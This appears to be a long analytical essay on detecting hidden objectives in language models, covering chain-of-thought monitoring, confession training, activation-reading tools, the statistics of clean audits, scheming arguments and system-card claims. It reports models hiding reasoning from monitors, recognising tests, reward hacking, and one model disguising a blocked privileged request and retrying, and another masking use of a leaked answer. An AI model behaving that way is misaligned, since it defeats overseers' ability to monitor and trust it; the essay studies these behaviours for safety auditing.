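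A model can depend on its written reasoning to reach an answer and still leave out something that affects the answer. This does not show that it could hide a long plan the same way, because a plan has many steps and each has to be represented somewhere. A preference that settles a close choice between two diagnoses, or between two ways of ending a conversation, has no steps to write down, so it could be easier to leave out.

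### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there.

The details are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A monitor read Astra's reasoning and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer. OpenAI scored the monitor with a measure called g-mean²:

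g-mean² = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches every real case but clears none of the innocent ones, so it scores 0.

Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote at length, but it remained in a few tests. In one of these, on health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning seemed to argue for them independently. Astra can also do far more without writing. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

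OpenAI measured how well models control their reasoning by giving them a problem along with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

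Most of the more alarming results depended on someone telling Astra to hide something, but the drop in ordinary tests did not. OpenAI also says that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. The main remaining gap is therefore misbehaviour that needs little reasoning, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

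Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers. These run activations through the same layers repeatedly, which allows more computation between written words. The experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it has not found the cause.

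The trend may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that made models' reasoning more informative, so that monitors could better predict the models' behaviour on three safety benchmarks. It worked both on models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately degraded and on unaltered models. Prediction is a useful test because reasoning that merely sounds candid won't help a monitor predict what a model does. The reasoning could still omit an aim that none of the benchmarks elicits.

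### Training a model to confess

If training can teach a model to deny having hidden aims, it may also be able to teach a model to admit them. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried this by training GPT-4.1 on only 770 short conversations. In each, the model answered a school-level factual question, correctly half the time and wrongly otherwise. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. None of the conversations involved secret aims.

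Li and colleagues then gave the model long tasks with a second, secret objective. As a travel agent, it had to book only American Airlines flights although they cost far more. As a tutor, it had to get the student's email address. Its instructions told it to keep the objective confidential. In control runs it had the ordinary task and no secret. Afterwards, they questioned it about its objectives and scored the answers with

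F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP counts true admissions, FP false admissions and FN false denials. If 97 of 100 models with a secret admit it, and one of 100 without a secret claims to have one, F1 is 194/198, or 0.98. Before training, the model always denied having a secret, so it scored 0. After training, its average score was 0.98, with a false admission rate between 0% and 1%.

The trained model also revealed what its secret objective was. Li and colleagues divided each objective into three details and counted a detail only if it came up in at least five of ten interrogations. They recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and none from the untrained model. Giving the model an innocent cover story made no difference on three of the four tasks. Starting with a multiple-choice question worked better than asking openly what the secret objective was, which led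 to more denials.

The control runs make this convincing, since a model that had simply learned to confess would have confessed in those runs too. Repeating the interrogation also helps identify details the model invented on the spot, but not a false story that it tells consistently.

The main limitation is that the objective was in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat something it had read. Li and colleagues tested whether a model would reveal secret instructions, not whether it could report an aim that training had put into its weights. The model admitted to the objective whether or not it had achieved it, which is consistent with it reporting its instructions. Claude's account of its arithmetic suggests that learned processes may be much harder to report, and even a model willing to be honest can't reliably report an aim it has no access to.

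### Asking about an injected concept

Testing whether a model has access to its own activations requires knowing something about them that the model cannot read in its prompt. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, did this in 2025 by injecting concepts. He compared a model's activations on text with and without some property, such as being in capital letters, to get a direction for that concept. He then added the direction to the activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

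At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials. It very rarely reported detecting anything when there was nothing to detect. Those empty trials control for a tendency to say yes, and requiring the model to name the concept guards against lucky guesses. An answer counts as detection only if it comes before the concept shows in the text, because a model that has already started writing about shouting could infer the concept from its own words.

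Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how such a report can be wrong. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to write it. The answer was usually no. If he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it was more likely to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it. The report evidently depended on the model's internal state, but the injection had made that state misleading, and the false explanation was as fluent as a true one.

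These results are good evidence that a model's reports about itself sometimes depend on its internal states, but they don't show that a model can report its aims. An injected concept is a single strong change in one direction, and even that went undetected most of the time. An aim might consist of many small influences spread across the weights, which could be harder to detect.

### Putting activations into words

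Another approach is to have a second model describe the first one's activations, so that the result doesn't depend on whether the first model discloses its aims. Barez and colleagues call a language model trained for this an activation verbaliser. One kind, the activation oracle, takes activations as part of its input and answers questions about them, such as "Is this model hiding something?", in ordinary language.

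The oracle is also a language model, so it can produce a plausible answer from very little information. If the activations reveal that the conversation is about refunds, it might guess the rest from what customer-service models are usually like. An investigator can test for this by giving the same question to a model that sees only the conversation. If that model does equally well, the activations added nothing. She can also swap in activations from a different conversation, which should change the answer, and test the oracle on planted objectives it was not trained on.

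A natural language autoencoder has a check built in. One model turns the activations *h* into a passage of text, and another has to rebuild the activations from that text alone:

h → text → ĥ, with error ‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the same idea as a sparse autoencoder, with sentences in place of a list of feature strengths. A vague description should give a poor reconstruction, but a low error doesn't guarantee that every sentence is true. The description might contain nine accurate sentences and an invented one that the second model has learned to ignore, or the two models might come to use ordinary words as a private code. Deleting or rewriting one sentence at a time would help expose both problems. If the description includes a sentence saying that the model wants to prolong the conversation, changing that sentence should change ĥ, and putting the new ĥ into the original model should change how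 it ends conversations.

Other tools don't rely on a second model's prose. The Jacobian lens, which Barez and colleagues also cover, is named after the table of slopes that gives the effect of a small change in each activation on each output. Slopes leave less room for invention than sentences do, but a word that comes out of such a tool may still reflect what the model has just read rather than what it is about to do. This happened in Pando with a simpler method of turning activations into words. Distinguishing the two requires an intervention.

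### What an admission adds and a denial does not

How much a model's answer should change our minds depends on how often models with and without a hidden objective would give that answer. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden objective, and 1% of the others would falsely report one. The table shows the probability that a model has a hidden objective, given its answer.

| Share of models with a hidden objective that admit it | Chance after an admission | Chance after a denial |
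|---|---|---|
| 97% | 92% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 77% | 7% |
| 5% | 36% | 10% |

The top row roughly matches the model that Li and colleagues trained, where a denial is nearly as informative as an admission. In the lower rows, a denial barely changes the starting estimate of 10%, while an admission still raises it considerably. Nobody knows which row applies to objectives that a model picked up in training and may be unable to report.

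An admission is this strong as evidence only if false admissions are rare. If 10% of models without a hidden objective admitted to one, an admission in the middle row would raise the chance of a hidden objective to only 25%. False admissions are easy to produce because a language model will continue a story about an AI with a secret. The attempt to make the AuditBench models more honest also led some of them to report faults they did not have.

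Still, an admission usually contains something to check. If the customer-service model says it asks extra questions when customers are about to leave, a tester can write some conversations in which the customer says goodbye and others in which nobody is leaving, then compare how many questions the model asks in each set. A denial doesn't suggest any experiment, so the tester has to think of one.

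## What it shows when a search finds nothing

Suppose a company has tested its customer-service model in thousands of conversations, had auditors inspect its activations, and asked it about its aims. Nobody found a hidden objective, and the company wants to say the model has none. Whether the results justify that claim depends on how likely these checks would be to miss a hidden objective if the model had one.

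The case against strong confidence goes like this:

1. To be confident that a model has no hidden objective, one needs evidence that would probably look different if it had one.
2. Good behaviour in tests would often look the same.
3. Inspection would often miss the objective too, or nobody knows how often it would.
4. Nothing else settles the matter.
5. So strong confidence that the model has no hidden objective is unwarranted.

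The conclusion is only about confidence. It is compatible with the model having no hidden objective, and with the search having been worth doing.

### How much a clean search should change your mind

People often say that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. As a general rule this is wrong. If finding something would make a hidden objective more probable, finding nothing has to make it less probable, or the search could only ever push the estimate up. But the drop can be tiny, and its size follows from Bayes' rule:

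P(hidden objective | nothing found) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here *p* is the prior, or the probability before the search, and *s* is the sensitivity. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the probability that the search reports a hidden objective in a model that has none.

With a prior of 10%, 100 out of 1,000 models would have a hidden objective. This prior is only illustrative, because nobody knows how common hidden objectives are. A search with 50% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate would miss 50 of those 100 models and correctly clear 855 of the other 900. Of the 905 models that the search cleared, 50, or about 5.5%, would have a hidden objective.

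| Sensitivity of the search | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 99.1% | 0.1% |

If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and a search that detects 10% of such objectives finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 9%. To lower it to one in a thousand, the search would have to detect about 99.1% of them. Average success rates in AuditBench ranged from 22% to 51%, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

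A method can be very informative when it finds something and nearly useless when it doesn't. Fossil hunting is an example. If two species share an ancestor, there were probably animals intermediate between them, but very few animals become fossils. Suppose a dig has a 10% chance of turning up an apparent intermediate if the species are related and a 0.1% chance if they are not. A find multiplies the odds of a common ancestor by 100, while an empty dig multiplies them by about 0.9.

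### Confidence without a search

Knowing how a system works can be evidence that something is absent, even if nobody has searched for it. We can be confident that a thermostat has no secret plans because we know what parts it has, and secret plans would require others. Such cases are therefore consistent with demanding evidence for claims of absence. Nobody can describe the workings of a large language model well enough to rule out secret plans in this way.

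Another objection is that whoever alleges a hidden goal should have to prove it. That is a fair rule for accusations, but it doesn't affect how probable the goal is.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, objects to the probabilistic account itself. Scientists who study the distant past often argue from what they haven't found, although they usually had little reason to expect a trace to survive. In Brewer's view, they are justified because assuming an absence gives them a basis for investigating related hypotheses. An auditor could likewise assume that a model has no hidden objective, notice that this assumption relies on her tools working on models of this kind, and test the tools by planting an objective in a copy of the model.

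When a search finds no hidden objective, researchers can reasonably assume for the time being that the model has none. But a company that tells its customers there is no hidden objective is presenting that assumption as a fact.

### A thousand clean conversations

The obvious objection to distrusting tests is that an aim which affects behaviour will show up if one tests enough. Statistics gives some support to this. If a model misbehaves in a proportion *r* of conversations, the probability that *n* independent conversations all go well is

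(1 − r)ⁿ

If the true rate were 0.3% or more, a search of 1,000 conversations would find no cases at most about 5% of the time. So after a search that finds none, statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. For *n* conversations, the limit is close to 3/*n*, which is why they call this the rule of three.

A rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 bad conversations a day for a company that handles a million. To bring the upper limit on the rate down to one in a million, the company would need to check about three million conversations and find no bad ones.

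The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose customers try to leave early in 2% of real conversations, and the model manipulates them every time. If the testers wrote no conversations like these, the model passes all 1,000 tests, although its true rate of manipulation is 2%, several times the limit the rule gives. A random sample of 1,000 real conversations would include about 20 such conversations, and the chance of including none is about two in a billion.

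Real use is a good test because there is a great deal of it and it avoids the differences between artificial tests and actual use. But someone has to read the conversations and recognise the misbehaviour, which is difficult when the model only asks one more friendly question than it should. Future use may also differ from past use, for example if customers unlock the coding assistant's test files.

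The argument that an aim does no harm if it never affects a model's behavior in use doesn't support a claim that the aim is absent. It is also little comfort if the aim would affect behavior only on the rare occasions when the most is at stake. It may be good enough for a company that only wants few bad conversations this month.

### Training until the tests pass

Passing an alignment test means less if the developer used the same test to correct the model. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* warns that training may improve a model's scores on alignment tests without changing its underlying misaligned motivations.

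Of the same 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden objective. A test with 50% sensitivity flags 50 of these, along with 45 of the other 900. If the developer discards every flagged model, 50 of the remaining 905, or 5.5%, have a hidden objective. Suppose she instead retrains the flagged models until they pass, and this removes the hidden objective from 10 of the 50 but removes only the sign that the test detected from the other 40. All 1,000 models then pass, and 90 of them, or 9%, still have a hidden objective.

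The split between 10 and 40 is invented, and retraining may work much better than that. But someone who hears only that the model passed can't tell which procedure the developer followed. Using tests that played no part in training or choosing the model would avoid most of the problem.

### Models that recognise a test

The rule of three fails completely if the model behaves well because it is being tested. *Scheming AIs* calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. A schemer needs what Carlsmith calls situational awareness, which includes understanding how it is trained. It would also have a reason to pretend on the tests people design to reveal its motives. Barez and colleagues also say that standard behaviour-based safety measures are not robust to this kind of deception.

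Suppose a model recognises a proportion *a* of the tests and always behaves well on those. Only the rest count, so the limit becomes

r < 3 / [(1 − a)n]

If it recognises 900 of 1,000 tests, the limit rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises all of them, there is no limit. The tester usually doesn't know *a*, so she can't calculate what limit her clean record supports.

A model's behaviour can depend on whether there are signs that it is being tested. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained the language model Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when it was told that it was being evaluated or could infer this. The researchers planted this harmless habit, so the experiment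 shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

A model that acts differently under test isn't necessarily scheming either. Llama Nemotron was acting out a description of itself, and a model might be more careful in tests because they look like exam questions. A difference between a model's behavior in tests and in use is a reason to distrust the test results, but by itself it is only weak evidence of a hidden aim.

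Developers can narrow the gap by making tests harder to tell from real use, for example by building them from real conversations. *Scheming AIs* suggests also making it hard for a model to tell a real opportunity to escape from a trap. A schemer would then have to spend effort checking, and might perform worse as a result.

### Inspection with an unknown success rate

Nobody knows how sensitive inspection is to objectives that nobody planted, though the sensitivity may not be low. An auditor can still use the formula by averaging over the sensitivities she considers possible. Suppose she thinks 10%, 50% and 90% are equally likely. The average is 50%, so after a clean result the chance of a hidden objective is 5.5%, the same as if she knew the sensitivity was 50%. She could claim 1.2% only if she knew it was 90%.

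Doubt about the method matters most when an auditor wants to be nearly certain. A search that finds nothing can lower the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 0.1% only if its average chance of detecting one is about 99.1%. If there is even a 1% chance that the method could not have worked on this kind of objective, for instance because the objective would not appear in the part of the network that the auditor examined, the average can't be above 99%, and the auditor can't get down to 0.1%. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability research.

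The best reason to inspect a model is that inspection doesn't rely on the model's good behaviour, so someone who reads its activations may catch deception that testers miss. But the probes that flagged sleeper agents needed a prompt containing the trigger, and an auditor without such a prompt may find nothing unusual in the activations.

### Two tests with the same blind spot

Companies usually run several kinds of check, but the extra ones help less if they fail in the same cases. If two methods each detect 90% of hidden objectives and their failures are independent, together they miss 1%.

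Suppose instead that neither method can detect a certain kind of objective, such as one that depends on a trigger nobody thinks of, and that this kind makes up 5% of all hidden objectives. Each method still misses 10% overall, so it misses 5 of the remaining 95 in every hundred, or 5.3% of them. Both methods together then miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

which is 5.3%, over five times as many as one would expect from unrelated failures. The table uses the same 10% prior and assumes that each method has unrelated false alarms in 5% of clean models.

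| Hidden objectives that neither method can detect | Missed by both | Chance of a hidden objective after two clean results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.12% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 0.64% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.2% |

The second method adds nothing in the last row. In the middle row, adding more methods with the same blind spot could never raise the share of hidden objectives found above 95%.

Two methods can miss the same hidden objectives even if they have little in common technically. A behavioural test and a probe may use the same prompts. The people running them may also work from the same list of suspected aims, in which case neither will look for an aim that isn't on it. To measure the overlap, researchers can run both methods on the same planted objectives and count how many both miss. If each method misses 10 out of 100, the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 10.

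### Counting the goals that training could produce

If hidden objectives were known to be extremely rare, even a poor search that found nothing would be enough to conclude that a model probably has none. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how likely a hidden objective seemed before the search, and people who have thought hard about this disagree widely. Most of the argument concerns scheming, which is narrower than having a hidden objective, since a model that merely favours long conversations is not scheming.

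*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form of a popular argument. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. *Scheming AIs* applies this to a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins. To do well, a model that is not a schemer must want something quite specific, such as gold coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, because any of these would give it a reason to collect coins now and gain power later. On this argument, training will probably produce a schemer because far more goals lead to scheming.

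The argument assumes that playing along is a good way for a model to gain power, which Carlsmith doubts. For example, training might keep changing the model's goals however well it performed, so there would be little point in pretending.

He also doubts that schemer-like goals are more likely just because there are more of them. Most arrangements of car parts are not cars, but factories build cars without difficulty. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and that each step of gradient descent could rule out at least half of the goals still in play. Then 100 steps, a small number for a large training run, would be enough to overcome the imbalance. He also compares this to choosing a restaurant. If Bob prefers Mexican food, we can infer little about where he had dinner from the fact that his neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

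Carlsmith is more persuaded by a weaker version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless there is a good account of why training would avoid them all. He admits that the argument is "unprincipled and informal".

### The counting argument for bad arithmetic

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody of the counting argument. A network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs. The number of ways to assign answers to the remaining pairs has about 430 million digits, and almost all of them get nearly every pair wrong. The counting argument therefore implies that a network that gets the 992 examples right should fail on new sums, but networks trained on this problem do generalise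 to them.

Networks can also learn bad solutions. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Their weights were often close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% of new examples right. Ordinary training evidently avoids the bad solutions, however many there are.

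Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. For example, a die lands on each face a sixth of the time, but if we treated every orientation as equally likely, we would expect dice to land on their corners.

This refutes the strict counting argument, which Carlsmith hadn't accepted anyway. In the discussion under the essay, some defenders reply that a proper count weights each goal by how readily training would produce it. One participant asks what the counting then adds. That objection seems to me only partly right, because the number of goals still matters when their weights are similar. But most of the argument now depends on the weights, and nobody has measured them for goals.

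The parody also has a weakness. A network that has learned to add wrongly will make mistakes on new sums, so the good record of trained networks on new examples is evidence that this rarely happens. But a schemer would also do well on new examples as long as it expected to benefit from doing so, so the same record isn't evidence that schemers are rare.

Belrose and Pope's second objection is that talk of an inner goal is misleading. In their example, a hospital's planning system generates many plans and chooses the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, it would find odd ones that the classifier happens to rate as low-risk, such as having staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers.

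That is a good reason not to assume that a system with an internal score will scheme to raise it. It is less reassuring about hidden objectives in general, because even if the system doesn't scheme, a patient waiting for an operation would still be dealing with one that steers towards something nobody asked for.

### Whether scheming is simple

A related argument starts from evidence that training tends to favour simple solutions. A schemer can have almost any goal, including a very simple one, whereas a model that truly has the goal of being honest and helpful has a complicated one, so training should favour schemers.

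*Scheming AIs* estimates how much complexity this could save. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complicated as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most

0.01 × 10¹² / 10⁴ = 10⁶

weights, or a millionth of the model. The real saving would be smaller still, because a schemer also has to understand honesty in order to fake it. Against this, a schemer has to work out that good performance serves its goal and keep checking whether the time has come to stop pretending. Carlsmith guesses that this extra reasoning costs more than the simpler goal saves.

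Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions in which a small change in input produces a small change in output, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically at a subtle cue. The sleeper agents show that networks can learn such a switch, but their developers trained them to do so. The tendency towards smaller changes may well make it rarer for a switch to develop by accident.

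### From 25% to 0.1%

Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is coherently goal-directed, understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than a human, and has been through standard training on varied, long, real-world tasks. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Carlsmith's figure assumes that several conditions hold, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain all of it.

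No search available today could close the gap between someone who puts the chance of a hidden objective at 25% and someone who puts it at 0.1%. After a clean result from a search with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, the first person should be at about 3.4% and the second at about 0.01%. To get down to 0.1%, where the second person started, the first would need a clean result from a search with about 99.7% sensitivity and the same false alarm rate.

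The claim that only inspection can settle whether a model is scheming is therefore true in a limited sense. If Belrose and Pope are right, we can justifiably be confident that a model isn't scheming before anyone inspects it. But their case depends on how training treats goals that lead to the same behaviour, and the experiments they cite are mostly about behaviour. Their estimate, like Carlsmith's, is a judgement and can't replace a measurement.

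### What training selects for

More recent accounts put less weight on counting and more on what training favours. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* discusses one such account and stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results afterwards, depending on the motivation behind it. It also concedes that the effect of reflection is an important omission. A model that reasons about its own aims might revise them in ways that training never rewarded or penalised.

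Marks and colleagues propose that a language model first learns to imitate a huge range of characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict how a training example will affect the model, they ask what sort of character would give the example's answer to its request.

This helps to explain a result that surprised many researchers. Language models trained on examples of insecure code written in response to ordinary requests also expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. People who would slip security holes into a stranger's program are rarely kind and honest elsewhere, so the training makes an unpleasant character more likely in general. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user's request explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing it was then just doing as asked. Researchers call this remedy inoculation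 prompting.

The coding assistant that deletes failing tests is a similar case. Exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task is called reward hacking, and on this account each reward for it is also a small piece of evidence that the Assistant is a cheat. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported broad misalignment after reward hacking in training. If this happens readily, an unwanted aim requires only a reward with a loophole, not a rare accident.

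An unwanted aim might also be easier to find if it is part of a broader character. A character that is hostile in many unrelated conversations will show up in ordinary tests, unlike one that misbehaves only when a customer is about to leave. So if the persona account is right, some unwanted aims are more likely to exist but also more likely to be caught.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the account covers, and they describe two extreme views. In one, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own, so any aims belong to the Assistant character. In the other, illustrated by a monster behind a friendly mask, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. A long record of good behaviour by the Assistant is fairly good evidence about the character but almost no evidence about whether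 the network has its own aims, because a network that was only playing the Assistant would produce the same record.

### Claims that a model does have hidden goals

The same standard applies to people who are sure that a model has a hidden goal. Our failure to understand a network is not evidence that it has such a goal, because we don't understand networks without hidden goals either.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by something like today's methods will have preferences very different from ours and will kill everyone in pursuing them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that they rely on analogies, such as one with evolution, and offer no theory that data could refute. Whether or not that is fair to everything they have written, an argument that would stay the same whatever researchers found inside a model can't justify much confidence about that model.

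Even an apparent discovery of a hidden goal may be mistaken. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the opening of its private reasoning themselves, with a remark about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. Claude then wrote that the goal was to make paperclips and that it would keep this secret. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's training would have encouraged this goal. Paperclips are the stock example in stories about AI takeover, so the model was probably completing a story the researchers had started.

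When hidden objectives are uncommon, false alarms like this can make up a large share of all alarms. With the 10% prior, 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden objective. A search with 50% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate flags 50 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, so only about 53% of the flagged models have a hidden objective. An alarm is a good reason to investigate a model further, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model has one.

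People can act while they are still unsure. A company could reasonably keep a model away from its payment systems because of a 5% chance that it has an unwanted aim, without claiming that the aim exists.

### "None found", "unlikely" and "none"

Companies and their critics often slide between three statements that need very different support.

"We found no hidden objective" describes a search. It is true whenever an honest search finds nothing, even if the search had no chance of succeeding. Its value as evidence depends on what the testers tried, whether the model had trained on the same tests, and how often the method finds objectives that researchers have planted.

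"A hidden objective is unlikely" is a claim about the model, and it depends on how probable a hidden objective seemed before the search as well as on the search itself. Two people who read the same audit can therefore reasonably disagree about it. If the prior probability was 10%, finding nothing with a method whose true sensitivity is 90% would justify saying "unlikely", but finding nothing with a method whose true sensitivity is 10% would add very little support for the claim.

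A search with a sensitivity below 100% cannot establish that a network has no hidden objective, no matter how often it is repeated. Establishing this would require an account of the network complete enough to rule out any other aim, and nobody has one for a large language model.

The customer-service company can still usefully report that it took a random sample of 1,000 of last month's conversations, that 20 of them involved a customer trying to leave, and that reviewers saw no attempt to keep those customers talking. By the rule of three, the model might still be trying to keep about one in seven departing customers talking.

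## What is claimed about deployed systems, and on what evidence

Companies that sell language models publish statements about their models' aims, mostly in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. These statements are usually more guarded than "our model has no hidden objective". People outside the companies often make stronger claims, either that a model has a hidden objective or that it has none. Assessing any of these claims requires knowing what counts as a goal and whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false.

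### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable model and the best-aligned model it had released, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what the company wants. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes the central claim, that Anthropic believes the model "does not have any significant coherent misaligned goals". Anthropic added that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. The two statements are compatible because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. Anthropic also notes that skill in software engineering and cybersecurity makes the model better at working around restrictions.

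The claim about goals is narrower than it looks. Anthropic trains its models towards a character described in a document called a constitution, so it is not claiming that the model has no goals beyond its instructions. The words "significant" and "coherent" also leave room for a minor aim or one that appears only in some contexts, so a model that asks departing customers an unnecessary question might still fit the description.

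Much of the evidence came from testing. The behavioural audit used about 30 measures and 2,300 sessions, according to *Overview*, hugobowne's summary of the system card. Anthropic also held a 24-hour review before its staff could use the model as a coding agent. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki page, the reviewers tested whether the model would smuggle out its own weights or underperform on purpose, and replayed a week of real coding requests.

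The review found no coherent misaligned goals. It also missed the most worrying behaviours, as hugobowne notes in *Section 4a*, and Anthropic learned of those by other means. These misses are limited, unplanned evidence that the review may not be very sensitive.

Inspection mainly helped Anthropic interpret misbehaviour in earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, software that reviews the model's commands blocked an attempt to start a process with elevated permissions. The model described the block as appropriate, then disguised the same request and tried again. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during such episodes, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous.

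hugobowne, in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, describes another episode, in which the model came across the answer to a problem by accident. It submitted the leaked answer but widened its stated margin of error to look less suspicious. An activation verbaliser gave the description "generating a strategic response to cheat while maintaining plausible deniability".

Anthropic concluded that these earlier versions knew they were being deceptive. It was also "fairly confident" that they were trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means rather than pursuing hidden goals. The active features are decent evidence of deception but not of its purpose, since a concealment feature could be active whether the model was hiding a shortcut or an aim of its own. The behaviour itself is better evidence for a shortcut, because a leaked answer is of little use except for completing the user's task.

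Anthropic's researchers also used inspection to check their tests. They estimated that in about 29% of transcripts from the main test suite, the model's internals represented the possibility that it was being tested, though its output didn't mention this. Excluding those transcripts would only slightly weaken the evidence that a behaviour is rare. If a behaviour never appeared in 2,300 sessions, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 0.13% on its rate, and discarding 29% of the sessions raises that limit to about 0.18%. This assumes that the researchers detected every such case and that the remaining sessions resembled real use.

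### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the risk from each model. It rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, but did not think these errors posed a significant safety risk for this model. It added that the same standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

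These ratings describe the risk of harm, not the probability that a model has a hidden objective. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes a fuller version, which concerns "significantly harmful outcomes that are substantially enabled by" the model's misaligned actions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and such an objective has a 1% chance of leading to serious harm. The risk of serious harm by this route is then 0.1%, which many people would call very low, even though a 10% chance of a hidden objective is not.

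Risk ratings for later models rely on earlier ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports "no new concerning alignment properties" compared with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated as very low risk. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, quotes the resulting rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". If Anthropic had overlooked something in Fable 5, finding nothing new in Opus 5 would not correct that mistake.

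Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the two configurations of a single model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in behavioural tests. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and inspection indicated that it was aware of breaking the rules as it did so. Anthropic (2026) later corrected the summary of this card, which gave the alignment risk as "low" instead of the "very low" in the body.

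By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 rated it "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating changed because of this behavior, not because anyone had discovered an aim inside a model.

Anthropic deserves credit for changing the rating, since a claim that no incident could change would be worth very little. But readers can't tell from "very low" and "low" whether the estimate rose by half or tenfold. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a related criticism about an earlier model, arguing that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods warrant, partly because the evaluating models came mostly from the same family as the model they evaluated. If these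 models all miss the same problem, their agreement is little evidence that the problem is absent. The paper does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", and its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as the most aligned in the world. Anthropic had written in June that Mythos 5 behaved better than other developers' models. Both claims to first place could have been true at the time, but ranking first doesn't show whether a model has a hidden objective.

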